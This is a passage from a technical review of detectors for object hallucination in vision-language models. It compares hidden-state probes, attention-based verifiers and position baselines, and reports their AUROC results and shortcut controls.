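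HARMONY uses a much larger classifier, a transformer called VisualBERT with 113 million parameters. Its inputs are the words of the question and answer, the probability of each answer token, and the hidden states from one layer at those positions. Mushtaq and colleagues argue that a simple network applied to hidden states ignores how the words of an answer depend on one another. For example, nearly everything in "The man is looking up" depends on "up".

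The HARMONY paper compares its method with a multilayer probe on hidden states, for which every fourth layer was also searched. Across three models and two datasets, HARMONY's AUROC was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than the probe's. But LARS, which is also a transformer and takes only the text and the token probabilities, beat the multilayer probe in all six comparisons as well. HARMONY beat LARS by only 1.3 to 4.1 points.

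That lead is the better estimate of what the hidden states contribute, though part of it may come from choosing the best layer, since LARS has no layer to choose. The rest of the advantage over the multilayer probe can be achieved without hidden states. Some of it may come from learning which questions tend to be hard, a shortcut that question-only classifiers also use.

### A graph of tokens and attention

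*UniProbe* (Samuel, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the structure of the model's computation by representing it as a graph. The nodes are the response tokens, plus the image patches and question tokens that the response attends to most. Each node carries its hidden state from one layer, and each image patch also carries its position in the image. For each response token, the graph keeps the strongest attention links to image patches, question tokens and earlier words.

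Three kinds of network then process the graph in turn, and this sequence repeats several times. A graph network passes information along the attention links, a vision transformer relates the image patches to one another, and a recurrent network processes the response tokens in order. A linear layer then gives each response token a probability of being hallucinated. When the model writes "bench", the detector can therefore use the hidden states of the patches that the model attended to, whereas a single-token probe has only the hidden state at "bench".

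The standard version reads the response in both directions, so it needs the finished text. A second version reads only forwards and can check each token as the model writes it. It cut object hallucinations by up to 55% and increased generation time by 6%.

On POPE, Samuel and colleagues report an F1 of 63.1, compared with 41.0 for the best earlier detector. If precision and recall are equal for each detector, theirs catches about 63% of hallucinations and the earlier one 41%, and the same percentages of their flags are correct. Some of the gain may come from training data, because they also fine-tune their detector on captions generated by the target model, with labels from CHAIR. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of this extra training from that of the graph.

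Ehsan and colleagues found some independent support for giving a probe access to the image tokens. Their linear probe on the response tokens of Qwen3-VL improved greatly when it could also use averaged groups of image tokens.

### Better detection or a better fit

If a larger classifier finds a more general sign of hallucination, its advantage should survive on a dataset it hasn't trained on. FaithSCAN offers the clearest test, because Tong and colleagues ran logistic regression through the same transfers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three models, and for the last two columns also over three other datasets:

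| Training data | Logistic regression, same dataset | FaithSCAN, same dataset | Logistic regression, other datasets | FaithSCAN, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalLoc questions | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| HaloQuest | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| VQA v2 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

When FaithSCAN is trained on HalLoc's questions, its advantage disappears on other data, so the extra capacity only improved its fit to that dataset. When it is trained on VQA v2, it keeps nearly all of its advantage, possibly because VQA v2 covers a wide range of ordinary questions, although one dataset isn't enough to establish that. Overall, FaithSCAN gains 0.04 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.01 on others. Both classifiers lose far more than that when they are applied to new data.

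VIB-Probe's results are more favourable to a large detector. Zhang and colleagues rotated, blurred or changed the brightness of the test images without retraining the detectors. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, the last-layer probe's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.77, while VIB-Probe's fell from 0.97 to 0.89. On COCO captions, the last-layer probe's fell from 0.72 to 0.63 and VIB-Probe's from 0.75 to 0.74. VIB-Probe also lost less when trained on one part of POPE and tested on M-HalDetect, where the last-layer probe's score dropped by 32%.

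VIB-Probe seems to learn something more robust than the probe it was compared with. The comparison doesn't show whether this takes 134 million weights, because the other probe used the last layer and had no information bottleneck. A fairer baseline would be a logistic regression trained on the same examples, using activations from a middle layer compressed to about 128 numbers.

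## Reading attention patterns and image patches

Some detectors take the attention weights themselves as input. These show where a head draws information from, but not what it takes from there. For an object's token at position $o$, the image attention mass of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ is the sum of the head's weights on the image tokens:

$$g^{(\ell,h)}(o)=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{image}}\alpha_{oj}^{(\ell,h)}$$

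A head's attention weights always add up to 1, even when nothing in the input is relevant to it. In many heads, the spare attention goes to the first token, which researchers call the attention sink. In LLaVA-1.5, this token marks the start of the text and comes before the image, so its hidden states are the same for every image. The sink attention $s^{(\ell,h)}(o)$ is the head's weight on that token. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, so each object token has 1,024 values of each kind.

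### Scores that need no training

The simplest approach is to add up the image attention and flag objects that receive little of it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, did this with a score called summed visual attention. Two other scores compare hidden states instead. Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Logit Lens*, proposed the contextual lens for checking whole answers. Park and Li (2025), in *GLSIM*, adapted it to single objects and introduced global-local similarity. They compared all three on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 5,000 images from COCO and 5,000 from Objects365, which has labels for 365 types of object. These are the AUROCs:

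| Score | What it measures | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed visual attention | Image attention mass, averaged over heads and summed over layers 5 to 18 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Contextual lens | The highest cosine similarity between the answer's average middle-layer hidden state and any image patch | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Global-local similarity | A weighted average of the object's similarity to the last query token and to the patches that best match its name | 0.84 | 0.73 |

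On Objects365, the first two were barely better than the probability that the model gave to the object's name, which scored 0.63.

It isn't clear that hallucinated objects receive less image attention than real ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, found no systematic difference in layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where attention to the image is strongest. Jiang and colleagues found a difference in layers 5 to 18, but *HaloProbe* found that it mostly disappears or reverses when comparing mentions at the same position in the caption.

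### Why an average over heads loses information

Suppose that when an object is absent, sink attention rises from 0.4 to 0.5 in one head and falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in another. The average is 0.45 with or without the object, so it is useless for detection, but the difference between the two heads separates the cases perfectly. A linear classifier can use that difference by giving one head a positive weight and the other a negative one.

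*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, hallucinated mentions have higher sink attention in 455 heads and lower in the other 569. Sink attention averaged over all the heads had an AUROC of 0.504, which is no better than guessing.

Averaging also makes image attention a weaker signal. Jiang and colleagues trained a small network on the 448 separate values from layers 5 to 18, and it reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.74 for their summed score on the same captions. Part of that gain must come from training on labels, which the summed score doesn't use.

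In *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by training classifiers on the separate values and on each layer's averages. Averaging lowered AUROC for both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on both POPE questions and COCO captions. They also found that the relationship between image attention and hallucination reverses between the two tasks, so a rule that low image attention means hallucination can't work for both.

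### The verifier in Verifier-Guided Decoding

Yang and colleagues' method, Verifier-Guided Decoding, checks each object as the model names it. Its classifier, the verifier, takes each head's attention values as separate inputs. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it has 2,051 inputs: 1,024 image attention values, 1,024 sink attention values and three measures of the model's confidence. These measures are the log-probability of the first token of the object's name, the entropy at that point and the gap between the two most likely tokens. If the name has several tokens, the verifier averages the attention values over them.

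The verifier is a logistic regression that estimates the risk that the object is hallucinated. Training adds an L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_k|w_k|$, to the usual loss, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. This penalty sets many of the weights to exactly zero. The more common L2 penalty uses squared weights and shrinks them without removing any.

Yang and colleagues trained the verifier on more than 4,000 mentions from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, with labels from CHAIR, and kept the training images out of the final tests. The table compares it with simpler signals from the same model:

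| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sink attention, averaged over all heads | 0.504 |
| The three confidence measures | 0.704 |
| Image attention, averaged over all heads | 0.811 |
| Best single head | 0.826 |
| Best single layer | 0.897 |
| Full verifier | 0.935 |

Verifiers fitted separately to six model configurations from the LLaVA, Qwen, InstructBLIP and Shikra families reached AUROCs of 0.927 to 0.939. Most of the signal remains after controls for object category and position in the caption.

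Confidence probably does poorly because a plausible object can be a likely next word whether or not it is in the image.

Keeping the heads separate explains only part of the verifier's advantage. With an L2 penalty, a classifier that used the confidence measures and sink attention scored 0.887, and adding image attention raised the score to 0.892. Switching to L1 then raised it to 0.935. A classifier with 2,051 weights and about 4,000 examples can easily overfit, much as Miyazato and colleagues' probes did on uncompressed hidden states.

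Wang, Jin and colleagues compare hidden-state probes with their own detector, which records how each head divides its attention among four sources: the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the text the model has already written. The detector measures how far this division is from the head's usual one for real objects, and a logistic regression combines the results. On COCO captions, its AUROC averaged 0.95 over six models, compared with 0.93 for VIB-Probe and 0.91 for a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attention detector needs only 3,073 weights, while VIB-Probe needs about 135 million.

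The last layer is again a weak baseline, so attention may not beat a good middle-layer probe. Attention's advantage also depends on the model's design. In Qwen3.5-9B, only 8 of the 32 layers use full attention, which leaves 128 heads to read. On that model's captions, the last-layer probe scored 0.97 and the attention detector scored 0.96.

### Masking the object

To test whether missing visual evidence causes these changes in attention, Yang and colleagues took 180 mentions of objects that were in the image, covering all 80 COCO categories. They kept the caption the same and compared the effect of masking the object with that of a sham mask, which had the same area but left the object visible. The comparison therefore separates the effect of losing the object from the effect of covering part of the picture.

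Two heads illustrate the opposite responses. The table shows attention with the object masked minus attention with the sham mask:

| Where the attention goes | Layer 31, head 16 | Layer 15, head 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Image | −0.058 | no change |
| Sink | +0.046 | −0.127 |
| The object's own name | not listed | +0.103 |
| Recent text | not listed | +0.019 |

In the first head, image attention falls from 0.264 to 0.206, and sink attention rises from 0.488 to 0.534. The rise is about four-fifths the size of the fall. In the second head, attention moves from the sink to the object's name and the recent text.

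Yang and colleagues explain the two responses with an identity. Let $z_j=q_o\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$ be the score that a head gives to position $j$ before it converts the scores into weights, and let $Z=\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The sink attention is $s=e^{z_{\text{sink}}-Z}$, so the effect of masking is

$$\Delta\log s=\Delta z_{\text{sink}}-\Delta Z$$

Sink attention can therefore rise either because the sink's own score rises or because the competition from other positions, measured by $Z$, falls. The sink comes before the image, so masking can't change its key vector $k_{\text{sink}}$. Its score can change only through the object token's query vector $q_o$.

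According to Yang and colleagues, the query in the first head no longer matches anything in the image, so the scores competing with the sink's fall while the sink's own score hardly changes. If the sink's score didn't change at all, a rise in its attention weight from 0.488 to 0.534 would mean that $\sum_j e^{z_j}$ had fallen by about 9%. In the second head, they think the query changes so that it matches the recent words better and the sink less well.

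The identity is true of any attention head, so it can't confirm this account by itself. The masking results show that removing an object can raise or lower sink attention. They are less informative about natural hallucinations, because the researchers supplied a caption that named the masked object. When a model hallucinates a bench on its own, something in the image or the text has led it to write "bench", and whatever led it to do so may also affect attention.

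The experiment also doesn't show that the attention changes cause hallucinations. Wang, Jin and colleagues say they can't tell from their results whether the changes are a cause, a consequence, or a partial attempt by the model to correct itself.

There is some evidence that particular attention heads contribute to hallucination. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) selected 32 heads whose attention to the image drops around hallucinated words and whose removal changes the probability of those words. Fine-tuning these heads and adjusting them during generation lowered the share of captions with a hallucination from 37% to 23%, but the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects present, with recall falling from 78% to 70%. Fine-tuning randomly chosen heads in the same layers didn't reduce hallucination.

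Masking can also be part of a detector. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* gives a small network the shift in attention and the model's probabilities before and after masking parts of the image. This requires running the model again on the masked image, whereas Yang and colleagues' verifier uses attention weights from the original run.

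### Rolling back a rejected object

In Verifier-Guided Decoding, the verifier scores each object once the model finishes writing its name. If the risk is above a threshold, the system rewrites the caption from that name onwards, much as Wang and Lai's does, with the object and its synonyms banned.

Yang and colleagues set the main threshold so that the verifier would accept 90% of real objects in its training data. The table shows percentages without and with the verifier:

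| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Shikra-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO: mentions that are hallucinated | 15.4 → 9.7 | 8.6 → 4.7 | 16.5 → 6.8 |
| COCO: captions with a hallucination | 50.0 → 34.8 | 27.4 → 15.8 | 53.4 → 20.2 |
| AMBER: mentions that are hallucinated | 7.8 → 4.4 | 7.4 → 1.9 | 11.4 → 4.3 |
| AMBER: real objects that the model names | 51.0 → 50.8 | 68.4 → 55.6 | 51.1 → 47.4 |

The COCO captions stayed about the same length, so shorter text can't explain the improvement. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost almost none of its real objects on AMBER, but Qwen2-VL-7B lost nearly a fifth of them. A threshold that keeps 90% of real objects in the training captions evidently doesn't always keep that many on other images.

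A stricter threshold, set to keep 70% of real objects, lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucinated mentions on AMBER to 2.8%. The share of real objects that the model named also fell, to 38.2%.

The 90% threshold should probably have reduced hallucinations on COCO more than it did. Suppose LLaVA-1.5-7B names 1,000 objects, of which 154 are hallucinated. The verifier would wrongly reject about 85 of the 846 real objects. If the scores of real and hallucinated objects follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.935 means that it would also reject about 124 of the 154 hallucinations. Deleting every rejected object would leave a hallucination rate of about 4%, but the measured rate was 9.7%. The rewritten text probably contains some new hallucinations that the verifier accepts, or the verifier may reject fewer hallucinations during generation than its AUROC implies.

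Rewriting doesn't help unless the system rejects the right objects. When Yang and colleagues used the same procedure with only the three confidence measures, the share of hallucinated mentions on AMBER rose from 7.8% to 8.5%. The full system took 2.73 seconds per caption, compared with 1.69 for ordinary generation.

The verifier can't run until the model has named the object. *HALMES* (2026) instead collects attention features from all the caption tokens before the noun and uses them to decide when to intervene.

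### Looking at individual patches

Image attention mass does not measure whether a head attends to one compact region or to scattered patches. The detector in *Beyond the Global Scores* (April 2026) uses this spatial information. It assumes that a real object's token should attend to a compact region and have a hidden state similar to those of some of the image patches.

The first measurement is attention dispersion. In each layer, the detector averages the attention maps of all the heads and keeps the 10% of patches with the most attention. It joins neighbouring patches into regions and discards very small regions, because isolated patches can act as sinks too. If $m$ is the attention on the regions that remain, and $\hat H$ is the entropy of attention over the other 90% of patches, scaled to run from 0 to 1, then

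$$\text{dispersion}=(1-m)\,\hat H$$

For example, an object with $m=0.4$ and $\hat H=0.8$ has a score of 0.48, while one with $m=0.1$ and $\hat H=0.95$ has a score of 0.86, so the second object is more likely to be a hallucination.

The second measurement is the cosine similarity between the object token's hidden state and each patch's hidden state in the same layer, averaged over the 5% of patches with the highest similarity. It resembles the contextual lens, but the detector computes it at every layer. The detector uses hidden states only to compute these similarities. It takes one dispersion score and one similarity score per layer, so a 32-layer model gives 64 inputs.

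The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on these inputs: gradient-boosted decision trees, a random forest and a small neural network. The data were captions for 4,000 COCO images, with labels from GPT-4o. They used 90% of the images for training and the rest for testing. The boosted trees gave these results:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
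| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The paper's summary claims "up to 90% accuracy", but the results don't include accuracy. The matching figure is the F1 of 0.90 for InternVL-2.5-8B on COCO captions.

The detector did much worse on LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to POPE questions, with an F1 of 0.41 and an AUROC of 0.75. Only 217 of the 3,556 answers were wrong, which helps explain the low F1 but not the lower AUROC.

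The two measurements seem to complement each other. In a separate test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, dispersion alone had an AUROC of 0.86, similarity alone 0.84 and the two together 0.92. *Beyond the Global Scores* also added both to a network trained on the features behind summed visual attention, which raised the network's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.89. The dispersion score still averages over heads, so it may lose some of the information that Yang and colleagues' verifier uses.

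Wang, Yang and colleagues check what the attended patches represent. They take the three patches that receive the most attention in layers 20 to 27 and apply the model's output matrix to their hidden states, a technique called the logit lens. This turns each patch into a word. If none of the words is close in meaning to the object's name, they flag the object as hallucinated. On LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 500 COCO images, the method had an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for summed visual attention.

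They also masked the most attended patches and had the model write the caption again. About two-thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared. Those that disappeared often came from ambiguous parts of the picture, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that the model called a bowl. The rest persisted and seemed to come from the context, such as a microwave in a description of a kitchen.

Hallucinations caused by a lookalike may be difficult for patch-based detectors to catch, because the model can attend to one compact region that resembles the hallucinated object. In an example from Park and Li, a model hallucinated a handbag next to a motorcycle. Similarity to the last query token, which reflects the whole scene, exposed the error, but similarity to the best-matching patches did not, probably because the motorcycle's leather seat looked like a handbag.

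## Token position and other shortcuts

A model that describes a photograph usually starts with the main subject and moves on to the details, and its hallucinations tend to come late in the caption. It also tends to mention a hallucinated object only once, but often mentions real objects again. A detector can exploit both patterns without using the image.

Chen and colleagues measured how well token position alone detects hallucination. Their baseline scores each object by how many tokens into the caption its name first appears. An object 90 tokens in gets a higher score than one 10 tokens in, whatever the objects are. On LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for COCO images, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.834.

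### Position against seven detectors

Chen and colleagues compared the baseline with seven detectors that need no training on labelled examples. Two use only the model's output, namely the probability of the object's token and the entropy at that point. The other five use internal signals: summed visual attention, the contextual lens, global-local similarity, internal confidence and the prelim attention score. Internal confidence applies the logit lens to every image patch at every layer and takes the highest probability found for the object's name. The prelim attention score adds up the attention from the object's token to earlier words of the caption, on the theory that hallucinations depend more on those words.

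These are the AUROCs on 5,000 COCO images, with labels from CHAIR:

| Model | Token position | Position divided by caption length | Summed visual attention | Best of the five internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.834 | 0.847 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.832 | 0.846 | 0.814 | 0.834 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.885 | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.739 | 0.742 | 0.793 | 0.793 |
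| InternVL2-8B | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.722 | 0.727 | 0.762 | 0.802 |
| Average | 0.797 | 0.805 | 0.813 | 0.828 |

Summed visual attention has the highest average of any single method, but it beats position by less than two points. For the two LLaVA models, position divided by caption length beats all seven detectors, although a system can compute it only once the caption is finished. The internal signals do slightly better relative to position on AUPRC. Summed visual attention averages 0.504, compared with 0.455 for position and 0.214 for guessing.

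Position is a weaker predictor on Objects365, where it averages 0.660, compared with 0.714 for global-local similarity. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, it is not much better than guessing (0.568 and 0.562). But on COCO, position still scores nearly as high as the best internal signal, even for newer models. It scores 0.783 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.763 for InternVL3.5-8B, and the best internal signal scores only 0.014 and 0.020 higher, respectively.

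Some of the baseline's success may come from missing annotations, because annotators are most likely to overlook small objects and models tend to mention those late in their captions. Chen and colleagues left out the word "orange" and, in a separate check, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the captions and remove words that didn't refer to an object in the picture. The check removed 10% to 15% of the objects for three of the models and didn't change the conclusions. But Claude saw only the text, so it couldn't have found objects that COCO's annotators missed.

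### Removing the sentences before an object

The scores of four internal-signal methods correlate strongly with token position on LLaVA-1.5-13B (0.70 or more). This doesn't prove that the methods depend on position, because objects mentioned later might actually have weaker support in the image. Chen and colleagues therefore changed an object's token position while keeping the object and the image the same.

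One experiment measured the effect of position by deleting all the sentences before the one with the object and computing the scores again. It used objects from the fifth sentence of a caption or later. Deletion moves the object closer to the start of the caption, but it also removes the earlier information about the scene. A second version therefore replaced the earlier sentences with filler of about the same length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." The filler removes most of the information and keeps the object roughly where it was. If a hallucination score falls by 1.0 after deletion and by 0.3 after replacement, position accounts for about 70% of the fall after deletion.

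On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for these shares of the fall in each score:

| Method | Share of the fall due to position |
|---|---|
| Contextual lens | 20% |
| Global-local similarity | 67% |
| Summed visual attention | 93% |
| Prelim attention score | 98% |

The two attention scores are probably so high because position is almost built into them. The words before the object share a fixed total of attention with the image, so deleting them leaves more for the image and lowers the hallucination score from summed visual attention. The prelim attention score falls even more directly, since there are fewer earlier words to add up. Filler of the same length takes up about as much attention as the original text, so it barely changes either score.

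Internal confidence didn't change, because it uses only the image tokens, which come before the caption. The two output-based scores mostly moved the other way. Many of the object names were harder for the model to predict without the earlier sentences, and both scores use low predictability as a sign of hallucination.

The direct effect of position was smaller in Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, although the attention scores still depended on it.

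### Replacing the photograph with a grey image

Chen and colleagues tested whether detectors use the image by replacing each photograph with a plain grey image, keeping the caption and its labels, and running the detectors again. A detector that uses the image should now score every object as a hallucination, so its scores should no longer separate objects labelled real from those labelled hallucinated.

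Without visual information, internal confidence and the two output-based scores fell to chance or below, while the contextual lens and global-local similarity fell to just above chance. Summed visual attention and the prelim attention score still detected hallucinations almost as well as before on the LLaVA models and InstructBLIP. Summed visual attention did get worse on Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. It was less sensitive to the image on Qwen3.5-9B than on Qwen3-VL-8B, so using a newer model doesn't guarantee a detector that relies more on the image.

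The grey image also helps sort hallucinations by source. If the model still predicts "bench" at the same point in the caption when given the grey image, the bench must come mainly from the text. If it predicts something else, the photograph contributed to the error. On LLaVA-1.5-13B's text-driven hallucinations, every internal-signal method beat the output-based scores, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. On the image-sensitive ones, the output-based scores did as well as the best internal signal.

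This suggests that internal signals are useful in fewer cases than their average scores imply. They are best at catching hallucinated objects, such as a bench, that the model would have named without seeing the picture, and they have no clear advantage when the model misreads something in the picture. However, the image-sensitive group may also include some text-driven hallucinations, because a blank picture is an unusual input and the model may behave oddly when given one.

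### Asking for the small objects first

Token position probably predicts hallucination because models describe large, obvious objects first and smaller, harder-to-recognise ones later. Chen and colleagues broke this pattern with a prompt that asked for the smallest and least obvious things first. A blind user might well want a description in that order.

Hallucinations then came much earlier in the captions. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers scored only objects that the model named under both the usual prompt and the new one. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, summed visual attention and the prelim attention score fell to near chance, and both did worse than internal confidence, the contextual lens and global-local similarity. The drops were also large on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, but smaller on the other three models.

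Most prompt changes won't do this. Asking for the most obvious objects first gave much the same results as the standard prompt, which is unsurprising, since the models tend to use that order anyway. A detector can therefore pass tests on several prompts and two datasets and still depend on the order in which the caption mentions objects.

### Why this is only a warning about trained probes

Each of the seven methods is a fixed formula with at most a few settings, such as the choice of layer. Chen and colleagues excluded classifiers trained on internal signals, so their percentages don't measure how much a hidden-state probe relies on position.

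They are still a good reason to check whether a probe relies on token position. Training favors any input that predicts the label, and position predicts it well. The hidden state at an object's name also depends on all the text before it, so it could easily encode the length of that text. Relative position was the most important input to Nath and colleagues' trained detector. But training can also teach a classifier to weigh evidence that a simple sum discards.

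Chen and colleagues come closest to a trained detector when they combine scores using logistic regressions fitted on 5,000 COCO training images. They started with position alone and added the other scores in groups. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone had an AUPRC of 0.51. Adding the two attention scores raised it only to 0.53. The contextual lens and global-local similarity then raised it to 0.61, internal confidence to 0.66, and the two output-based scores to 0.71. AUROC rose by 0.06 overall, to 0.89.

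The scores contain plenty of information beyond position, and some of it is in scores that do poorly by themselves. Which scores contain it depends on the model. On Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the attention scores added a good deal to position, and the output-based scores added less than they did on LLaVA.

### Simpson's paradox in image attention

*HaloProbe* examines a trained detector and first explains why average image attention seems to work. Across all mentions in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, real objects receive more image attention than hallucinated ones, but at most individual positions they receive less or about the same. This kind of reversal, where the overall trend disagrees with the trend in each part, is called Simpson's paradox.

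Some invented numbers show how it can happen. Suppose 80% of real objects come early in the caption and 80% of hallucinated ones come late, and attention to the image declines as the caption gets longer:

| | Attention when early | Attention when late | Average over all mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Hallucinated objects | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Hallucinated objects get more attention than real ones in both columns, but their overall average is lower because most of them come late in the caption, when all objects get less attention. A detector that flags low attention would do fairly well on these captions, but only because it would be picking out objects mentioned late.

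Repetition adds a second distortion. The model attends less to the image when it repeats an object's name, and hallucinated objects are more often first mentions. At any given position, repeated mentions therefore lower the average image attention for real objects, which makes attention for hallucinated ones look unusually high. When *HaloProbe* compares only first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and hallucinated objects almost disappears.

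This applies to attention averaged over heads and over layers 5 to 18. *HaloProbe*'s own detector uses the values for separate heads instead.

### Separating the caption's clues from the model's

*HaloProbe*'s detector has 4,102 inputs. Most describe how much attention each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads gives to its 20 most attended image patches, and how evenly it spreads that attention. These are measured both at the object's token and at the next step. Three more inputs summarise the model's output scores. The last three are external features taken from the caption: the object's position, how often the caption repeats it, and whether this is its first mention.

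A network trained on all of these features at once could rely on the three easy ones and learn little from the rest, but dropping the easy ones would lose useful information. *HaloProbe* instead trains two networks and combines their outputs. Its probabilities are for a mention being correct, so a high value in the formulas below means the object is probably real.

Let $x_e$ be the external features and $x_i$ the internal ones. The first network trains on resampled data in which, for each value of $x_e$, half the mentions are real and half are hallucinated. Position can't predict the label in such data. The network's output $f$ is the probability that a mention is real under this artificial balance, and because the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

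$$\frac{f}{1-f}=\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{real},x_e)}{P(x_i\mid\text{hallucinated},x_e)}$$

The right-hand side measures how strongly the internal features favour a real object over a hallucinated one at that point in a caption. The second network trains on the natural captions and uses only position and repetition. Its output $g$ is the ordinary probability that a mention with those features is real. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from the two networks:

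$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{g}{1-g}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the final probability:

$$p=\frac{fg}{fg+(1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the internal features slightly favour a real object, with $f=0.6$. For an early mention with $g=0.9$,

$$p=\frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1}=\frac{0.54}{0.58}\approx0.93$$

For a late mention with $g=0.6$, the same internal evidence gives

$$p=\frac{0.6\times0.6}{0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4}=\frac{0.36}{0.52}\approx0.69$$

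The chance of a hallucination is 7% in the first case and 31% in the second. If the internal features favour neither side, $f$ is 0.5 and $p$ equals $g$.

This is the usual correction for balanced training, except that the base rate varies with position and repetition instead of being the same for all mentions. The final score therefore still uses position, which is appropriate as long as late objects really are riskier. The benefit is that a separate, tiny network models the position effect. If a new prompt put small objects first, refitting $g$ and keeping $f$ might be enough. That would require the internal features to mean the same thing at each position under both prompts, which *HaloProbe* doesn't test.

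### How much of HaloProbe's score comes from position

To see which inputs matter, *HaloProbe* replaces some of them with random noise. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Inputs left intact | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.501 | 84.6% |
| Position, repetition and first mention | 0.817 | 83.9% |
| The same three, plus output scores | 0.828 | 84.4% |
| Attention and output scores | 0.921 | 88.1% |
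| All inputs | 0.935 | 90.0% |

The three external features reach 0.817 without access to the model. Attention accounts for most of the improvement beyond that, and output scores add very little. A detector given only noise still gets 84.6% accuracy by accepting every object.

Attention to the image declines through the caption, so a classifier can partly infer position from attention. The 0.921 therefore does not show that the internal features hardly need position. Balancing the test set by position is a better check, because it makes real and hallucinated mentions equally common at each point in the caption. On the balanced set, the AUROC of a network trained on the natural data falls from 0.922 to 0.876, so position supplies about a ninth of the network's advantage over guessing.

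Balanced training hardly changes this ranking. Its AUROC on the balanced test is 0.877, compared with 0.876 for ordinary training. Accuracy improves more, from 72.5% to 77.6%. The balanced network seems to set a better threshold for such data without being much better at telling which of two objects is more likely to be hallucinated.

*HaloProbe* also tests the cases where position is most misleading, namely hallucinated objects at tokens 10 to 30 and real objects at tokens 110 to 130. A detector trained the ordinary way classifies 52.7% of these correctly on average, and the factorised detector classifies 62.3% correctly. This is a real improvement but still a poor result, since accepting every object would score 50% if the two groups count equally. A system that relies on the factorised detector will often miss a hallucinated object in the first sentence.

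The detector is still useful on ordinary captions. When GPT-5 removed the objects the detector flagged, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucination fell from 51.6% to 17.6%, and the F1 score for naming the right objects did not drop.

### Comparing like with like

The verifier in Verifier-Guided Decoding uses the attention of each head, so it could be picking up an object's position in the caption. It could also be learning which kinds of object are often hallucinated. Yang and colleagues checked for both. A classifier that used only an object's category and position had an AUROC of 0.794. The verifier had an AUROC of 0.935 with or without these two controls.

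That second result does not rule out the possibility that the verifier relies heavily on an object's position and category, because supplying them again will add nothing if the attention features already reveal them.

The more convincing test compares mentions within matched strata, which are groups that share a category and a similar position. A hallucinated bench near the end of one caption is compared only with real benches near the end of others, so knowing that benches or late objects are more likely to be hallucinated doesn't help much. The verifier's AUROC within these groups was 0.882. It kept nearly nine-tenths of its advantage over guessing, close to the result of *HaloProbe*'s position-balanced test, which used similar features. Matching controls for position less well when the groups are wide, because later mentions in a group that spans 50 tokens may still be more likely to be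 hallucinated.

Both results come from detectors that use attention. They make it likely that a good hidden-state probe also uses more than token position, but that would have to be tested separately.

### Baselines a probe study should report

A probe should at least be compared with a position baseline computed on exactly the same mentions. Published baselines can't replace this, because differences in how studies sample captions and whether they count repeated mentions can change the score. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, position alone had an AUROC of 0.834 in Chen and colleagues' data, position and category together had 0.794 in Yang and colleagues' data, and position with repetition had 0.817 in *HaloProbe*'s data. A probe with an AUROC of 0.85 would look respectable against the lowest of these baselines but barely useful against the highest.

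Object identity is the next shortcut to control for. The simplest baseline scores each mention of an object by how often that object was hallucinated in the training captions. If forks are hallucinated in 40% of their mentions and dogs in 2%, it will rank every fork above every dog. A probe at the object's token can also rank mentions this way.

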